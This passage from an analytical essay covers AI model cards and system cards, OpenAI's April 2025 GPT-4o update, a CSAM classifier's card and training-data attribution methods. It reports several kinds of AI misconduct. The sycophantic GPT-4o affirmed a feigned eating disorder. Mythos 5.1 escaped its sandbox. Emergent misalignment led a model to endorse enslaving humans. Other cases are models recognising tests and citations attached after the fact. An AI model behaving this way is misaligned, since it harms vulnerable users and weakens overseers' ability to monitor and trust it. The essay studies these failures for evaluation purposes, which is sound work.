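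In *Impact Assessment Card*, Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues (2025) tested whether a short document serves readers better than a long one. The participants were 235 people in the United States: 65 AI developers, 65 compliance experts and 105 members of the public. The study compared a card, which lists an AI system's benefits, risks, safeguards and data in short phrases and tables, with a longer report containing the same kinds of information.

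Each person wrote two emails, one after reading a card and one after reading a report. The documents described two invented supermarket systems, a checkout that recognises customers' faces and a camera that reads number plates. Participants chose whether to support each system. Two of the researchers rated the emails from 1 to 5 without knowing which document the writer had read.

| Group | Email quality, report | Email quality, card | Average time, report | Average time, card |
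|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 2.17 | 3.53 | 7 min 40 s | 6 min 5 s |
| Compliance experts | 2.31 | 3.59 | 9 min 55 s | 7 min 24 s |
| Members of the public | 1.91 | 2.92 | 6 min 34 s | 5 min 26 s |

Across all three groups, the average rating was 3.33 with the card and 2.12 with the report. The gains were between 0.9 and 1.3 standard deviations, which is large for a study of this kind. About 70 per cent of the public preferred the card, as did 58 per cent of each professional group.

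Emails scored highly if they were specific to the system and drew on its risks, data, benefits and safeguards. The card covered the same topics in a form that was easy to copy from. The experiment therefore shows that people could find and use the information more easily, but not that they made better judgements. There was no correct decision about either system, and because both were invented, nobody could test whether readers had learned to anticipate the systems' errors. Some participants, including developers, also found the card too simple for a complex decision.

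Bogucka and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Bracamonte and colleagues in which people without technical training rated short model cards as easier to understand than long ones. The short cards also made the AI seem slightly less trustworthy. Whether that is a drawback or an advantage depends on whether the AI deserved the extra trust.

*Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) collected reactions to AI labels that resemble energy ratings for household appliances and Nutri-Score, a colour-coded grade for food. The researchers considered the labels valuable because they are accessible, but found that people could have difficulty understanding the technical content and what the measurements meant. They recruited participants through social media, which probably attracted people already interested in such labels. They also designed and presented the labels themselves, so some participants may have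 been polite about them.

A label might also affect which model people choose. The closest evidence is the download experiment by Liang and colleagues, which used full model cards.

### Testing whether readers can predict a model

None of these studies of datasheets, model cards and labels tested whether readers became better at predicting what a model would do. The closest recent experiments studied explanations of individual decisions rather than documentation, and most of them measured how people felt.

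In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), 128 people looked at charts meant to explain a model's decisions, with and without commentary written by a language model. On average, they rated their own understanding 3.61 out of 5 without the commentary and 3.96 with it, a difference of about a third of a standard deviation. Trust rose slightly less, from 3.76 to 4.01. Both measures are self-ratings, which fluent but wrong commentary could raise just as much.

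Higher trust can be a sign of worse understanding. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) used multiple-choice questions to test how well people understood charts explaining biased models, and separately measured how well they thought they understood. Trust was lower when tested comprehension was higher, which is reasonable, since a person who sees that a model is unfair ought to trust it less. Trust also varies from person to person for reasons unrelated to the model. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), an experiment on telling ordinary users about a model's limitations, found a significant link between people's trust during the task and their general propensity to trust.

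*CausalXRL* (2026) included a direct test of prediction. Participants learned the rules of a simple strategy game, then saw positions from games played by an AI program and chose from a list what would happen a few steps after each one. The researchers randomly assigned people to an experimental or a control group, which makes it possible to separate the effect of an explanation from ordinary skill at the game.

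The same design would work for a model card. For the imaginary drug-advice model, which does much better in English than in Spanish, researchers could show readers 100 new questions, half of them in Spanish, and ask how likely the model was to get each one right. The *Brier score* is a standard way to mark such estimates. Researchers would count each right answer from the model as 1 and each wrong one as 0, then average the squared differences between the estimates and these results. Lower scores are better.

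| What the card reports | The reader's estimates | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| The average only | 94.3% for every question | 0.149 |
| Results by language | 97% for English, 70% for Spanish | 0.120 |
| Results by language, and by age for Spanish | 97% for English; 50% for Spanish questions about patients over 65, 90% about younger ones | 0.100 |

These scores assume that the model does as well on the new questions as it did in the developer's tests, that half of the Spanish questions concern patients over 65, and that readers understand and use every figure on the card. Real readers would probably do worse, and the experiment would measure by how much. Asking only whether the model would be right or wrong would be a cruder test, because it would not distinguish a reader who knew the average from one who knew the results by language. Both would answer "right" every time, since the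 model is right more often than not even in Spanish.

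## Cases where documentation met a deployed model

Real releases offer a rougher test of whether documentation helps people predict a model's behavior. A developer publishes what it knows, people start using the model, and sometimes a failure comes to light. The test is whether a careful reader of the documentation could have expected it. One such case proves that the failure is possible, and a candid account from the developer may explain how it happened. But it doesn't show how often the failure happens, because that would require also counting the conversations that went well, which users don't report.

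### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. Users complained that the model had become *sycophantic*, meaning it flattered them and agreed too readily. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a DeepLearning.AI article, repeats Bloomberg's example of a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness, which ChatGPT wrote. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday 27 April to limit the damage. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

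In a short first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It published a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on 2 May 2025. In post-training, OpenAI has the model write responses, scores them with several *reward signals*, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial when tested separately, together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy.

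An example with invented numbers illustrates how that could happen. Suppose a frank reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on user ratings, while a flattering reply scores 0.5 and 0.9. If the main signal counts for 90 per cent of the total, the frank reply wins by 0.76 to 0.54. If the two signals count equally, the flattering reply wins by 0.70 to 0.60, and training pushes the model towards flattery. OpenAI published no such figures and called its explanation an early assessment.

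OpenAI had tested the update with sets of questions on subjects such as maths, coding and personality. Its safety tests mostly concerned malicious users, but also covered answers about suicide and health. Staff experts spent time talking to the model, and a small number of users tried it in an *A/B test*, which compares people's reactions to two versions. The question sets generally gave good results, and the users seemed to like the new version. Some of the experts said it felt slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style, and none explicitly flagged sycophancy.

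OpenAI's Model Spec, its public statement of how its models should behave, discourages sycophancy, and people at the company had discussed the risk for a while. But none of the tests used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The experts were uneasy about the update, but its results were good, and OpenAI released it. The company later described this as the wrong decision.

The A/B test was a particularly poor check because its measures included thumbs-up ratings, the same kind of feedback the update had trained the model to get. A model that had learned to flatter people would be expected to do well on the test.

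Documentation gave outsiders almost no chance to foresee the update's sycophancy. OpenAI wrote system cards for "big new launches" and considered this update too subtle to announce. It also admitted that its release notes contained too little about the changes. A system card in the usual form might have made matters worse, because it would have listed the good results and had no entry for sycophancy. The only real warning was the experts' feeling that something was off, which has no obvious place in a table of scores.

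OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let problems with behaviour block a release, even when the evidence was hard to quantify. It also said it would announce subtle updates and explain their known limitations, as it already did for major launches.

OpenAI's later documentation covers more of the model's everyday behaviour. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT 5.5*, a review of the system card for a 2026 model, describes tests that used material resembling ordinary traffic to measure how often the model gave overconfident answers, pretended to be human, or passed off a partial answer as complete. But the tests on mental health and self-harm recorded only whether a reply broke OpenAI's policy. Mowshowitz cares more about whether the reply helps or harms the user, which is also the concern with sycophancy, because a reply can comply with policy and still encourage someone in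 a bad decision.

OpenAI did not estimate in either account how many of ChatGPT's users, then 500 million a week, received sycophantic replies, or how much more common such replies became. It is also unclear how much of the problem remains. Eight US states sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging among other things that ChatGPT is designed to be agreeable and reinforces delusions, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT* (2026). These are allegations, and they also provide little information about how common sycophantic replies are.

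### A model card for detecting images of child abuse

Online platforms look for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in two main ways. *Hash matching* compares each upload with digital fingerprints of images that people have verified as abusive. New images have no fingerprint on file, so platforms also use *classifiers*, models that estimate how likely an image is to show abuse.

*Why AI ‘Model Cards’ Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* (François, Mitchell and colleagues, 2026) explains that some suppliers train these classifiers on confirmed abuse images, while others combine a nudity detector with a program that estimates age. The second kind can miss an image in which the child's face isn't visible. Until November 2026, buyers typically couldn't find out which kind a supplier used, how often the classifier missed AI-generated images, or whether it worked equally well for all skin tones.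 Some organisations gave up on the tools because they couldn't evaluate them.

On 16 November, OpenAI released a classifier for child sexual abuse material (CSAM), free to vetted organisations, and published a model card with it. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which receives reports of CSAM in the United States, helped train and evaluate the classifier. According to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026), this was the first model card for any CSAM classifier. ROOST makes free safety software that works with the classifier, so it had an interest in the launch.

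The card gives substantial detail on *recall*, the share of abusive images that the classifier flags, and *precision*, the share of flagged images that are abusive. OpenAI broke down the results by age, race and sex, and those for race showed a serious weakness. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, report that the main signal flagged 61.3 per cent of abusive images tagged as Black, against 84.5 to 90.3 per cent for the other racial groups. It missed 38.7 per cent of the images tagged as Black, roughly two and a half to four times the share it missed for the other groups.

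A platform that knows this can lower the threshold for everyone and hire more reviewers, or refuse to treat a low score as proof that an image is harmless. Lowering the threshold only for images of Black children would be hard, because the platform would first have to sort every upload by race. OpenAI also disclosed that the classifier does worse on images of the youngest children and that nobody had tested it on video, so a video platform would need another tool.

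Precision is harder to carry over from a card to a platform, because it depends on how common abusive images are:

precision = r × p / (r × p + f × (1 − p))

Here r is recall, f is the false positive rate, and p is the share of all images that are abusive. For example, an imaginary classifier has a recall of 85 per cent, wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless images, and is run on a million images from two sources.

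| Source of the images | Abusive images | Found | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test set, half of it abusive | 500,000 | 425,000 | 5,000 | 98.8% |
| Platform, 1 in 10,000 abusive | 100 | 85 | 9,999 | 0.8% |

The classifier is equally good in both rows. A platform that expected 98.8 per cent precision would hire far too few reviewers and might start banning innocent users. OpenAI explains in the card why precision on real traffic can differ so much from precision on a test set.

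Scanning training data can produce false alarms on a large scale. In 2025, Amazon scanned images and videos from the public web before training its models on them, and filed 1,098,047 reports of suspected child sexual abuse material. Human reviewers later confirmed 4,376 of the reports, and Amazon withdrew the other 99.6 per cent.

OpenAI also compared the classifier with its existing tool on images that users had uploaded. It estimated that the new one would flag 48 per cent fewer images while finding about as many abusive ones, and that a flagged image was about twice as likely to be abusive, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). The second estimate follows from the first, since finding the same number of abusive images among 52 per cent as many flags makes each flag 1/0.52, or about 1.9, times as likely to be right. The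 comparison is only relative, so precision could have risen from 1 to 2 per cent or from 40 to 77 per cent.

Reviewers at fal, an early partner, confirmed 72 per cent of the classifier's high-confidence flags as new abuse material. SafetyKit, another early partner, found that the classifier detected 90 per cent of cases involving drawings or animations. The first figure is precision for high-confidence flags at one company and the second is recall for one kind of image, so a platform with different users can't assume it would get the same results.

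Rodriguez and colleagues want OpenAI to find out why the racial gap exists and to show that it is shrinking. They also point out that the gap is meaningful only to the extent that the test set is realistic, and that American racial categories don't measure physical appearance. Nobody can tell whether competing classifiers are better or worse, because their makers publish no model cards. OpenAI called for shared, independent tests. The article's praise is slightly less credible than its criticisms, because Margaret Mitchell, who helped invent model cards, and ROOST's Camille François co-wrote it.

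The card is clearly useful to a buyer. Because the card is only a few weeks old, there is still little evidence on whether it predicts how the classifier will perform on other people's platforms.

### What OpenAI disclosed about GPT-5.5

The system card for GPT-5.5 shows that it scored 96.3 per cent on OpenAI's test of resistance to prompt injection, down from 99.8 per cent for GPT-5.4 Thinking. The failure rate therefore rose about 18-fold, from 0.2 to 3.7 per cent. A company that lets the model read email from strangers could have learned from the card, before any attack, that upgrading might make this less safe.

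It is less clear how much less safe the model is. Mowshowitz considers 99.8 per cent too high for a realistic test and complains that OpenAI doesn't explain exactly what it measured. He compares the figure with a result for GPT-5.4 Thinking that Anthropic published in the card for its own Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic is a competitor, so this isn't independent testing, but it did give readers a second measurement of the same model. From the two cards, he expects GPT-5.5 to be about as vulnerable as its predecessor or modestly worse, a much smaller difference than 18 times.

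OpenAI also reported that GPT-5.5 took more misaligned actions than GPT-5.4 in some tests. It suspected that false positives might explain part of the apparent increase, and planned to investigate. Mowshowitz replied that a developer that hasn't had time to check its own test should assume the worst until it has. That seems right for a buyer too, at least when being wrong would have serious consequences.

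Individual factual claims by GPT-5.5 were 23 per cent more likely to be correct than those by GPT-5.4, but its responses contained an error only 3 per cent less often, because it made more claims in each response. The smaller improvement is the relevant one for someone asking about ibuprofen, who needs the whole reply to be right. OpenAI measured the improvement on conversations in which users had already complained of false statements. Mowshowitz notes that this choice favours any new model, because the conversations were selected for the old model's failures.

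Outside testers have sometimes added to a developer's findings before release, as when they found that Mythos 5.1 had escaped its sandbox. Readers can then watch for similar behavior, but one escape isn't enough to estimate how often the model would try to escape in actual use.

### Failures that the tests weren't built to find

Mowshowitz's larger objection to the GPT-5.5 card is that he isn't confident its tests would detect a new alignment problem or a new dangerous ability. He relied instead on his general impression, including people's reactions to the model, and judged it unlikely to pose big new risks.

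OpenAI tested its own monitoring software, which looks for misbehaviour in records of what the model did. The software caught 20 of the 21 most severe cases, and 69 per cent of all 63 cases when OpenAI included borderline ones. With only 21 severe cases, the true detection rate for such cases could plausibly be as low as 76 per cent. More cases would narrow that range, but they wouldn't help with kinds of misbehaviour nobody had thought to look for, because these would be missing from both the software's targets and the test.

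OpenAI had conceded much of this after the GPT-4o episode. "Our evals won't catch everything," it wrote, adding that real-world use helps it spot subtle or emerging problems that the tests miss. This fairly describes what happened in April 2025, but it also means that some users encounter problems before OpenAI identifies them. OpenAI's planned optional early testing phase would at least let some of those users volunteer.

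Mowshowitz wants every leading developer to run all the tests that any of them runs. That would catch problems known to one company and overlooked by another, and make cards easier to compare. It would have helped less with sycophancy if no company had been testing for it before releases. Models that recognise when they are being tested also pose a problem for any fixed set of questions.

Developers do replace tests that have stopped being informative. In the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI reported that its recent models scored almost perfectly on its standard test of requests for forbidden content. It planned to stop publishing those results and created a harder set, which still tests how models handle requests for forbidden content.

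Harder questions also make the scores a worse guide to ordinary use. For ChatGPT Images 2.0, OpenAI ran prompts designed to produce images that break its rules. In the mode that reasons before drawing, 464 of 6,944 attempts produced such an image, and the safeguards missed 58 of them, or 0.8 per cent of all attempts. OpenAI warns in the card that these prompts don't represent normal use. The rate for ordinary users is probably much lower, but measuring it would take a sample of ordinary requests.

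## Tests of whether retrieved training text explains an output

OpenAI could connect GPT-4o's flattery to the model's training because the company knew what it had just changed. Someone who starts from an answer and searches the training data has weaker evidence of the cause, because the search returns documents that resemble the answer, whether or not they caused it.

### Estimating what a document changed

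A document's *causal influence* on an output is how much the output would change if developers had left the document out of training. Since retraining for every document is impractical, researchers estimate the change, often with *influence functions*, a technique that Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang adapted from statistics to neural networks in 2017. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give the formula as:

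I(z, q) = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here z is a training document and q is the query, a question together with the answer under investigation. L is the loss, which is high when the model assigns a text low probability. The *gradient* ∇L(z) lists, for each weight in the model, how fast the loss on z changes as that weight changes, and ∇L(q) is the same for the query. The raised T turns the query's gradient into a row, so the multiplication produces a single number. H, the *Hessian*, is a table of how sharply the average loss over the training data curves as the weights change, and H⁻¹ is its inverse. A high score means that removing z should make the answer less probable. Dividing the score by the number of training documents gives the estimated rise in the loss on q. Some papers put a minus sign in front because they calculate the effect of giving z more weight.

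Suppose a model had only two weights, and the gradient for an answer about ibuprofen was (2, 1). A medical leaflet has the gradient (3, 0) and a football report has (0, 4). Without the Hessian, the leaflet scores 2 × 3 = 6 and the football report 1 × 4 = 4. Now suppose the loss has a curvature of 1 along the first weight and 8 along the second. Removing one document would hardly move the second weight, because the rest of the training data holds it in place. Including the Hessian divides each weight's contribution by its curvature, so the leaflet still scores 6 but the football report scores 4/8, or 0.5.

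For a model with 8 billion weights, the Hessian would have 64 billion billion entries. Working methods therefore replace it with something smaller or leave it out, and differ mainly in how they do so. The formula also assumes that training has minimized the loss, but developers of large models rarely train that far. Even retraining is an imperfect standard, because two runs on identical data can differ by chance, and removing one document at a time misses the combined effect of many similar documents. According to *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026), several studies of language models have found that influence estimates only weakly match the effects of removing or reweighting data.

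### The first fact-tracing tests

In *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*, Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022) set up the first quantitative test of *fact tracing*, which means finding the training examples that taught a model a fact. They gave the language model mT5 extra training on sentences labelled with the facts they express. For each fact that the model got right only after this training, they checked whether each tracing method ranked the sentences expressing it near the top.

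The researchers scored each method by *mean reciprocal rank*. A method gets 1 for a question if its highest-ranked correct sentence comes first, 1/2 if it comes second, 1/3 if third, and so on, and the researchers average these scores. BM25, which does not use the model, scored 0.78. The best gradient method, TracIn, scored 0.62, and adding a comparison of the model's activations raised this to 0.68. The gradient methods also had an easier task than they would in practice, because they only had to rank a shortlist that was certain to contain the correct sentences.

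Akyürek and colleagues suspected that the test favoured BM25. The questions shared many words with the correct sentences, and mT5 had probably partly learned some of the facts earlier, which leaves little change for a gradient method to detect. They therefore invented facts about entities that appeared under varying names, such as "entity-4" and "IV-entity". On these invented facts, TracIn scored a perfect 1.00 and BM25 scored 0.88.

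A deeper problem with the first test is its assumption that the model learned a fact from the sentences that state it. The test counts any such sentence as correct, which is corroborative attribution. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023) checked this assumption in *TRAK* by removing sentences and retraining the model. Removing the sentences chosen by TRAK, their gradient method, reduced accuracy on the facts in question by 34 per cent. Removing the sentences labelled as stating the facts reduced it by only 12 per cent, and removing BM25's choices reduced it by 10 per cent.

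The model kept most of its knowledge after losing the sentences that stated it, which seems odd at first. Park and colleagues suggest some explanations. A model could work out which country has the largest pyramid from one sentence that puts the pyramid in Giza and another that puts Giza in Egypt. It could also learn from a pattern, so that "a person from Bulgaria is Bulgarian" helps it call someone from Korea Korean. Errors in the labels may account for part of the gap, but probably not all of it.

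### Tracing facts through 160 billion tokens

Those experiments concerned a short period of extra training. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, studied pre-training, where models learn most of what they know. They trained a model with 8 billion weights on 365 million passages from the web, about 160 billion tokens. For 5,415 facts, they searched all the passages with BM25, an embedding model called Gecko, and TrackStar, a gradient method they designed for this scale.

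The researchers scored each method in two ways. First, they had another language model judge whether the retrieved passages stated the fact. Second, they trained the finished model for one more step on a retrieved passage and measured how much more probable the right answer became.

| Method | Facts with a supporting passage in the top 10 | Mean reciprocal rank | Average change in the answer's probability |
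|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 84.5% | 0.687 | +0.83% |
| Gecko | 82.6% | 0.636 | +0.54% |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | 0.338 | +2.11% |

BM25 was much better than TrackStar at finding text that states a fact, but TrackStar's passages affected the model about two and a half times as much. The same pattern appeared in a smaller collection of Wikipedia sentences, where a poor search was a less likely explanation. There, sentences already labelled as stating the fact raised the answer's probability by 0.52 per cent, compared with 0.90 per cent for the sentences TrackStar chose.

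The second measure shows how a passage affects a model that has already been trained, not what would have happened if the passage had been left out of training. One more statement of a well-known fact may have very little effect on a trained model, even if earlier statements were essential. The judge used in the first measure also made mistakes. People who checked samples of its verdicts found that 13 per cent of the passages it accepted didn't state the fact and 11 per cent of those it rejected did.

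Many of the passages TrackStar retrieved are plausible influences. For a question about a Dutch writer's native language, the top passage stated that he was born in Amsterdam. Others mentioned only one of the two entities in the fact, perhaps making a common answer such as "English" more likely in general. Some were noise. For the fact that Cadillac was founded in Detroit, the top result was a podcast listing with no visible connection to the company or the city. As the models grew and trained for longer, the passages TrackStar retrieved stated the facts more often, so the gap between passages that influence an answer and passages that state it may narrow in better models.

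Tracing can also help explain wrong answers. Chang and colleagues examined 1,592 questions that their model got wrong, and for 28.5 per cent of them TrackStar found a passage that supported the model's answer. Often that answer was correct under another reading of the question. For example, the model placed Victoria Park in the United Kingdom, and London does have a Victoria Park, but the test's expected answer was Australia. For most of the other errors, the passages matched the question only partly, which suggests that the model was guessing from incomplete information.

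### What happens when the supporting text is gone

Models can still learn a fact after researchers remove the documents that state it from the training data, so those documents are not the only cause of the learning. *Rewriting History* (2025) describes experiments that removed every text mentioning both halves of a fact, such as a person and their birthplace. The models learned less, but their accuracy stayed 31 to 67 percentage points above that of always guessing the most common answer. The learning stopped completely only when researchers removed the wider set of texts that mentioned the entities at all. In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026), a model still recalled many facts in Persian after researchers had removed the Persian sentences that paired the subject with the answer.

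Sindlinger and colleagues used such removals to test influence functions directly. They trained pairs of small models, one on a full collection of text and the other on the same collection without the sentences that contained a certain fact or grammatical pattern. They kept only the test items that the first model got right and the second got wrong, which gave them good reason to think the removed sentences had caused the first model's correct answers.

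The best influence method did fairly well on grammar. For sentences like "There are few cars", up to 86 per cent of its top ten sentences contained the same pattern, but for words such as "himself", only 30 per cent did. Many of the remaining sentences were still relevant. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn "the boy hurt himself".

Facts were harder to trace. With a model trained on Wikipedia, only 19 per cent of the top ten sentences mentioned both halves of the fact, and 66 per cent mentioned just one. For the fact that Paris is the capital of France, a sentence mentioning only one half could be any sentence about Paris that doesn't mention France. The results also included fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", which the researchers blame on an adjustment that gives too much weight to very short texts. The models were small and each experiment used a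 single training run, so the percentages could well differ for a commercial model.

Someone tracing the warning about ibuprofen therefore can't rule out pages that never mention the two drugs together. A high influence score doesn't prove that a surprising document contributed, because the score could reflect a real indirect cause or an artefact of the method.

### Why benchmarks disagree about BM25

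Later benchmarks have ranked the methods differently, largely because of how their designers chose the text. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) replaced names in the training text with related but wrong ones, such as Google for Microsoft, so that supporting documents shared fewer words with the questions. With the largest model tested, BM25's top 50 results included 31 per cent of the supporting documents, while the top 50 from a method that compares gradients included 63 per cent. But comparing the model's activations, which is simpler and needs no gradients, did just as well, and one basic gradient method did worse than BM25.

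The researchers also tested whether the methods could find a few dozen toxic examples hidden among 10,000 harmless ones. Gradient methods did reasonably well until the researchers added examples in which an assistant politely refuses a toxic request. The methods then flagged many of these refusals as toxic because their style resembled that of the harmful examples. Ordinary toxicity classifiers were almost unaffected. A developer who cleaned the data by influence score alone could delete the examples that taught the model to refuse.

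Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, changed one property of the training data at a time to find out what makes the methods fail. They taught a model invented facts, such as that a made-up function always returns a certain value, so that no earlier text could have been the source. TRAK found about 90 per cent of the right documents when each fact had one document, but fewer than 10 per cent when each had 50 differently worded documents. Its score fell close to zero when they added irrelevant documents phrased like the test questions. BM25 did well throughout because each function had a unique name, which made the right documents easy to find.

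Repetition is normal in real training data, so this is a serious weakness. Yu and colleagues trace much of it to two choices in the calculation. The first is averaging over the whole document, which dilutes the effect of the few tokens that may state the fact. The second is the usual loss, which gives less weight to tokens that the model already predicts confidently. If the model gives a token the probability p, the usual gradient is (1 − p) times the gradient under an alternative loss, the *negative log-odds*. A token predicted at 99 per cent therefore counts for a hundredth as much as it would under the alternative loss, even when it states the fact.

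Switching to the alternative loss and scoring each document by its ten strongest tokens raised the share of documents found by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method. In a removal test on the real facts from the 2022 benchmark, removing the text TRAK selected and retraining reduced accuracy by 40 per cent with the alternative loss, compared with 8 per cent without it. The 8 per cent is far below the 34 per cent that Park and colleagues had measured for TRAK on the same benchmark, which suggests that these results are sensitive to experimental details. Yu and colleagues tested only answers one token long, so it is unclear how much the changes would help with a paragraph of medical advice.

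### What OLMoTrace's relevance scores measure

OLMoTrace avoids these calculations by looking for exact matches, on the assumption that text sharing an answer's wording is likely to have influenced it. Liu and colleagues evaluated the tool on the 98 conversations they had used to time it. An expert rated the first five documents shown for each conversation from 0 to 3. For an answer about breast cancer symptoms, a page on heart attack symptoms would score 0, a page on cancer in general would score 1, a page on a side effect of breast cancer treatment would score 2, and a page on a symptom specific to breast cancer would score 3.

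In an early version of the tool, the expert's ratings averaged 1.90 for the first document and 1.43 for the top five. The researchers then had GPT-4o rate the same version. Its scores were slightly lower, at 1.73 and 1.28, but mostly agreed with the expert's (rank correlation 0.73). They used GPT-4o's ratings to adjust the tool, and the final version scored 1.82 for first documents and 1.50 for the top five. About 63 per cent of first documents got a 2 or 3, so more than a third were off topic or too general.

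Liu and colleagues tuned the tool on the same conversations they used for its final scores, so those scores may be slightly too high. No person rated the final version. More importantly, the scale measures whether a document is about the right subject, so a document could get the top score without having affected the answer. The researchers themselves warn users not to interpret the documents as causes. The documents are still a reasonable place to start looking for a cause, as they were when Ai2 tracked down the source of the wrong cutoff date.

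### Training a model to name its source

A developer could instead train a model to identify which dataset an answer came from. In *DEBUGLM*, Mo, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave each of five datasets its own tag. The datasets covered invented authors, medical advice, common misconceptions, unsafe requests and hazardous knowledge. They trained models to add the right tag after an answer whenever a special debugging marker came before the question. They then asked new questions from the same datasets and counted how often each method identified the right dataset.

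| Method | Llama-3-8B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 58.0% | 57.2% |
| Embedding search | 90.9% | 91.7% |
| Separate classifier with about 1 billion weights | 98.0% | 98.6% |
| DebugLM | 95.9% | 95.7% |

DebugLM beat both kinds of search, but a small separate model trained to sort answers by dataset beat DebugLM. The comparison was somewhat unfair to the alternatives, which received only the answer, while DebugLM also received the question. This matters most for the hazardous-knowledge questions, which were multiple choice. BM25 traced none of those answers correctly, probably because they were so short.

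Mo and colleagues believe that the model has learned where its knowledge came from, and point out that it still named the right dataset when they reworded the questions or asked for one-letter answers. However, a model that had only learned which subjects belong to which dataset would pass those tests too. If Llama had already learned during pre-training that ibuprofen can weaken lisinopril, it would probably still name the medical dataset when asked about this in debugging mode. The researchers would count that as correct, even though removing the dataset might not change what Llama says about the drugs. Retraining the model without a dataset and checking which answers changed would distinguish the two possibilities, but the researchers did not do this.

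The method still helps a developer decide which dataset to inspect first, and it worked with finer tags, including one for each of 199 invented authors. It can't be added to a model after training, and it may make a model less capable. Llama's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 58.6 to 52.1 per cent after the training, and Qwen's fell from 70.1 to 68.7 per cent. Some of that loss might have come from the extra training itself and not from the tags.

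### Traits that leave no trace in the text

Unlike the tests above, *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) showed that training text can affect outputs it has nothing to do with. The researchers told a model that it loved owls, had it write lists of numbers, and filtered out everything except the numbers. They then trained a second copy of the original model on the lists. The copy named owls as its favourite animal about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 12 per cent before the training. When the lists came from a model trained to behave badly, copies trained on them sometimes gave hostile or dangerous answers to harmless questions.

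The effect largely disappeared when the two models had different origins, so the numbers don't seem to contain a hidden message that any reader could decode. More likely, the first model's preference for owls slightly changes the probability of many tokens, including digits. When a copy that starts from the same weights learns to reproduce those changes, it also becomes more like the first model in other ways, including its preference for owls.

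Searching by content would not find this cause. The lists don't mention owls, so an exact-phrase search and BM25 have nothing to match, and an embedding of a list of numbers is unlikely to be close to that of a question about animals. An influence method could in theory flag the lists, because it compares effects on the weights rather than words. But TRAK failed on this kind of repetition, where the influence is spread thinly over thousands of lists, and someone shown the top ten results would see only numbers.

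A datasheet could be more useful here than a search if it recorded which model generated the data, what instructions that model had, and whether that model shares an origin with the one being trained. Describing the content only as filtered lists of numbers would be accurate but would give no warning. Anthropic's half page on training data for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 mentions data generated by other models but doesn't give these details, so an outsider couldn't use it to assess the risk.

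In emergent misalignment, by contrast, the troublesome data is visible, but it affects behaviour far beyond its subject. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers requests for code with insecure code and doesn't mention the flaws. On a set of questions unrelated to programming, the resulting model gave misaligned answers, such as saying that AI should enslave humans, about 20 per cent of the time, while the original model gave none.

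Searching the 6,000 examples for text about enslaving humans would find nothing. Searching the pre-training data would probably find science fiction, which may well have supplied the wording but was already there before the model began to answer this way. Yu and colleagues name emergent misalignment as one of the problems for which people might want data attribution, and warn that scores for whole documents can be unreliable when the evidence is in only a few tokens.

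Even a search for insecure code could mislead a developer. In a comparison run, the user in each example asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class, and the assistant supplied it. The code was just as insecure, but the model trained on these examples did not become misaligned. The misalignment seems to have depended on the assistant harming a user who hadn't asked for insecure code. A datasheet would therefore have to describe what the user wanted and whether the assistant was honest, as well as the subject and quality of the code. Even then, a reader could hardly have predicted the result before the experiment, and a developer would still need to test the trained model on subjects far removed from its new data.

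## Tests of whether a model used the documents it cites

It is much easier to test how a document in a RAG system affects an answer than to test the effect of training data, because an experimenter can remove the document, or change a date in it, and ask the question again. Several groups have used such experiments to check whether models cite the documents their answers came from.

### What makes a citation faithful

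*Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2025) introduces the distinction between correct and faithful citations. A citation is faithful if the system retrieved the document, the document supports the claim, and the document had a causal effect on the claim.

If someone asks for the capital of Germany, a system might retrieve one page stating that it is Berlin and another praising Berlin's nightlife. If the model takes the answer from the first page and cites it, the citation is faithful. If the model produces "Berlin" from parametric memory and then attaches the first page because it agrees, it has *post-rationalised*. The reader cannot tell these cases apart because the sentence and citation are the same. The reader could detect the problem only if the model cited the nightlife page, which contains the word "Berlin"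 but does not support the answer.

Models also make the more visible mistake of not citing all the evidence an answer needs. Buchmann and Gurevych (2025), in *Citation Failure in LLMs*, gave 18 models questions with about 20 documents each and measured how much of the necessary evidence the models cited when they answered correctly. When one document was enough, every model with at least 3 billion weights cited it more than 95 per cent of the time. On questions that required combining facts from several Wikipedia passages, GPT-5.2 did best, citing 87 per cent of the necessary passages, while Llama-3.1-8B cited 54 per cent.

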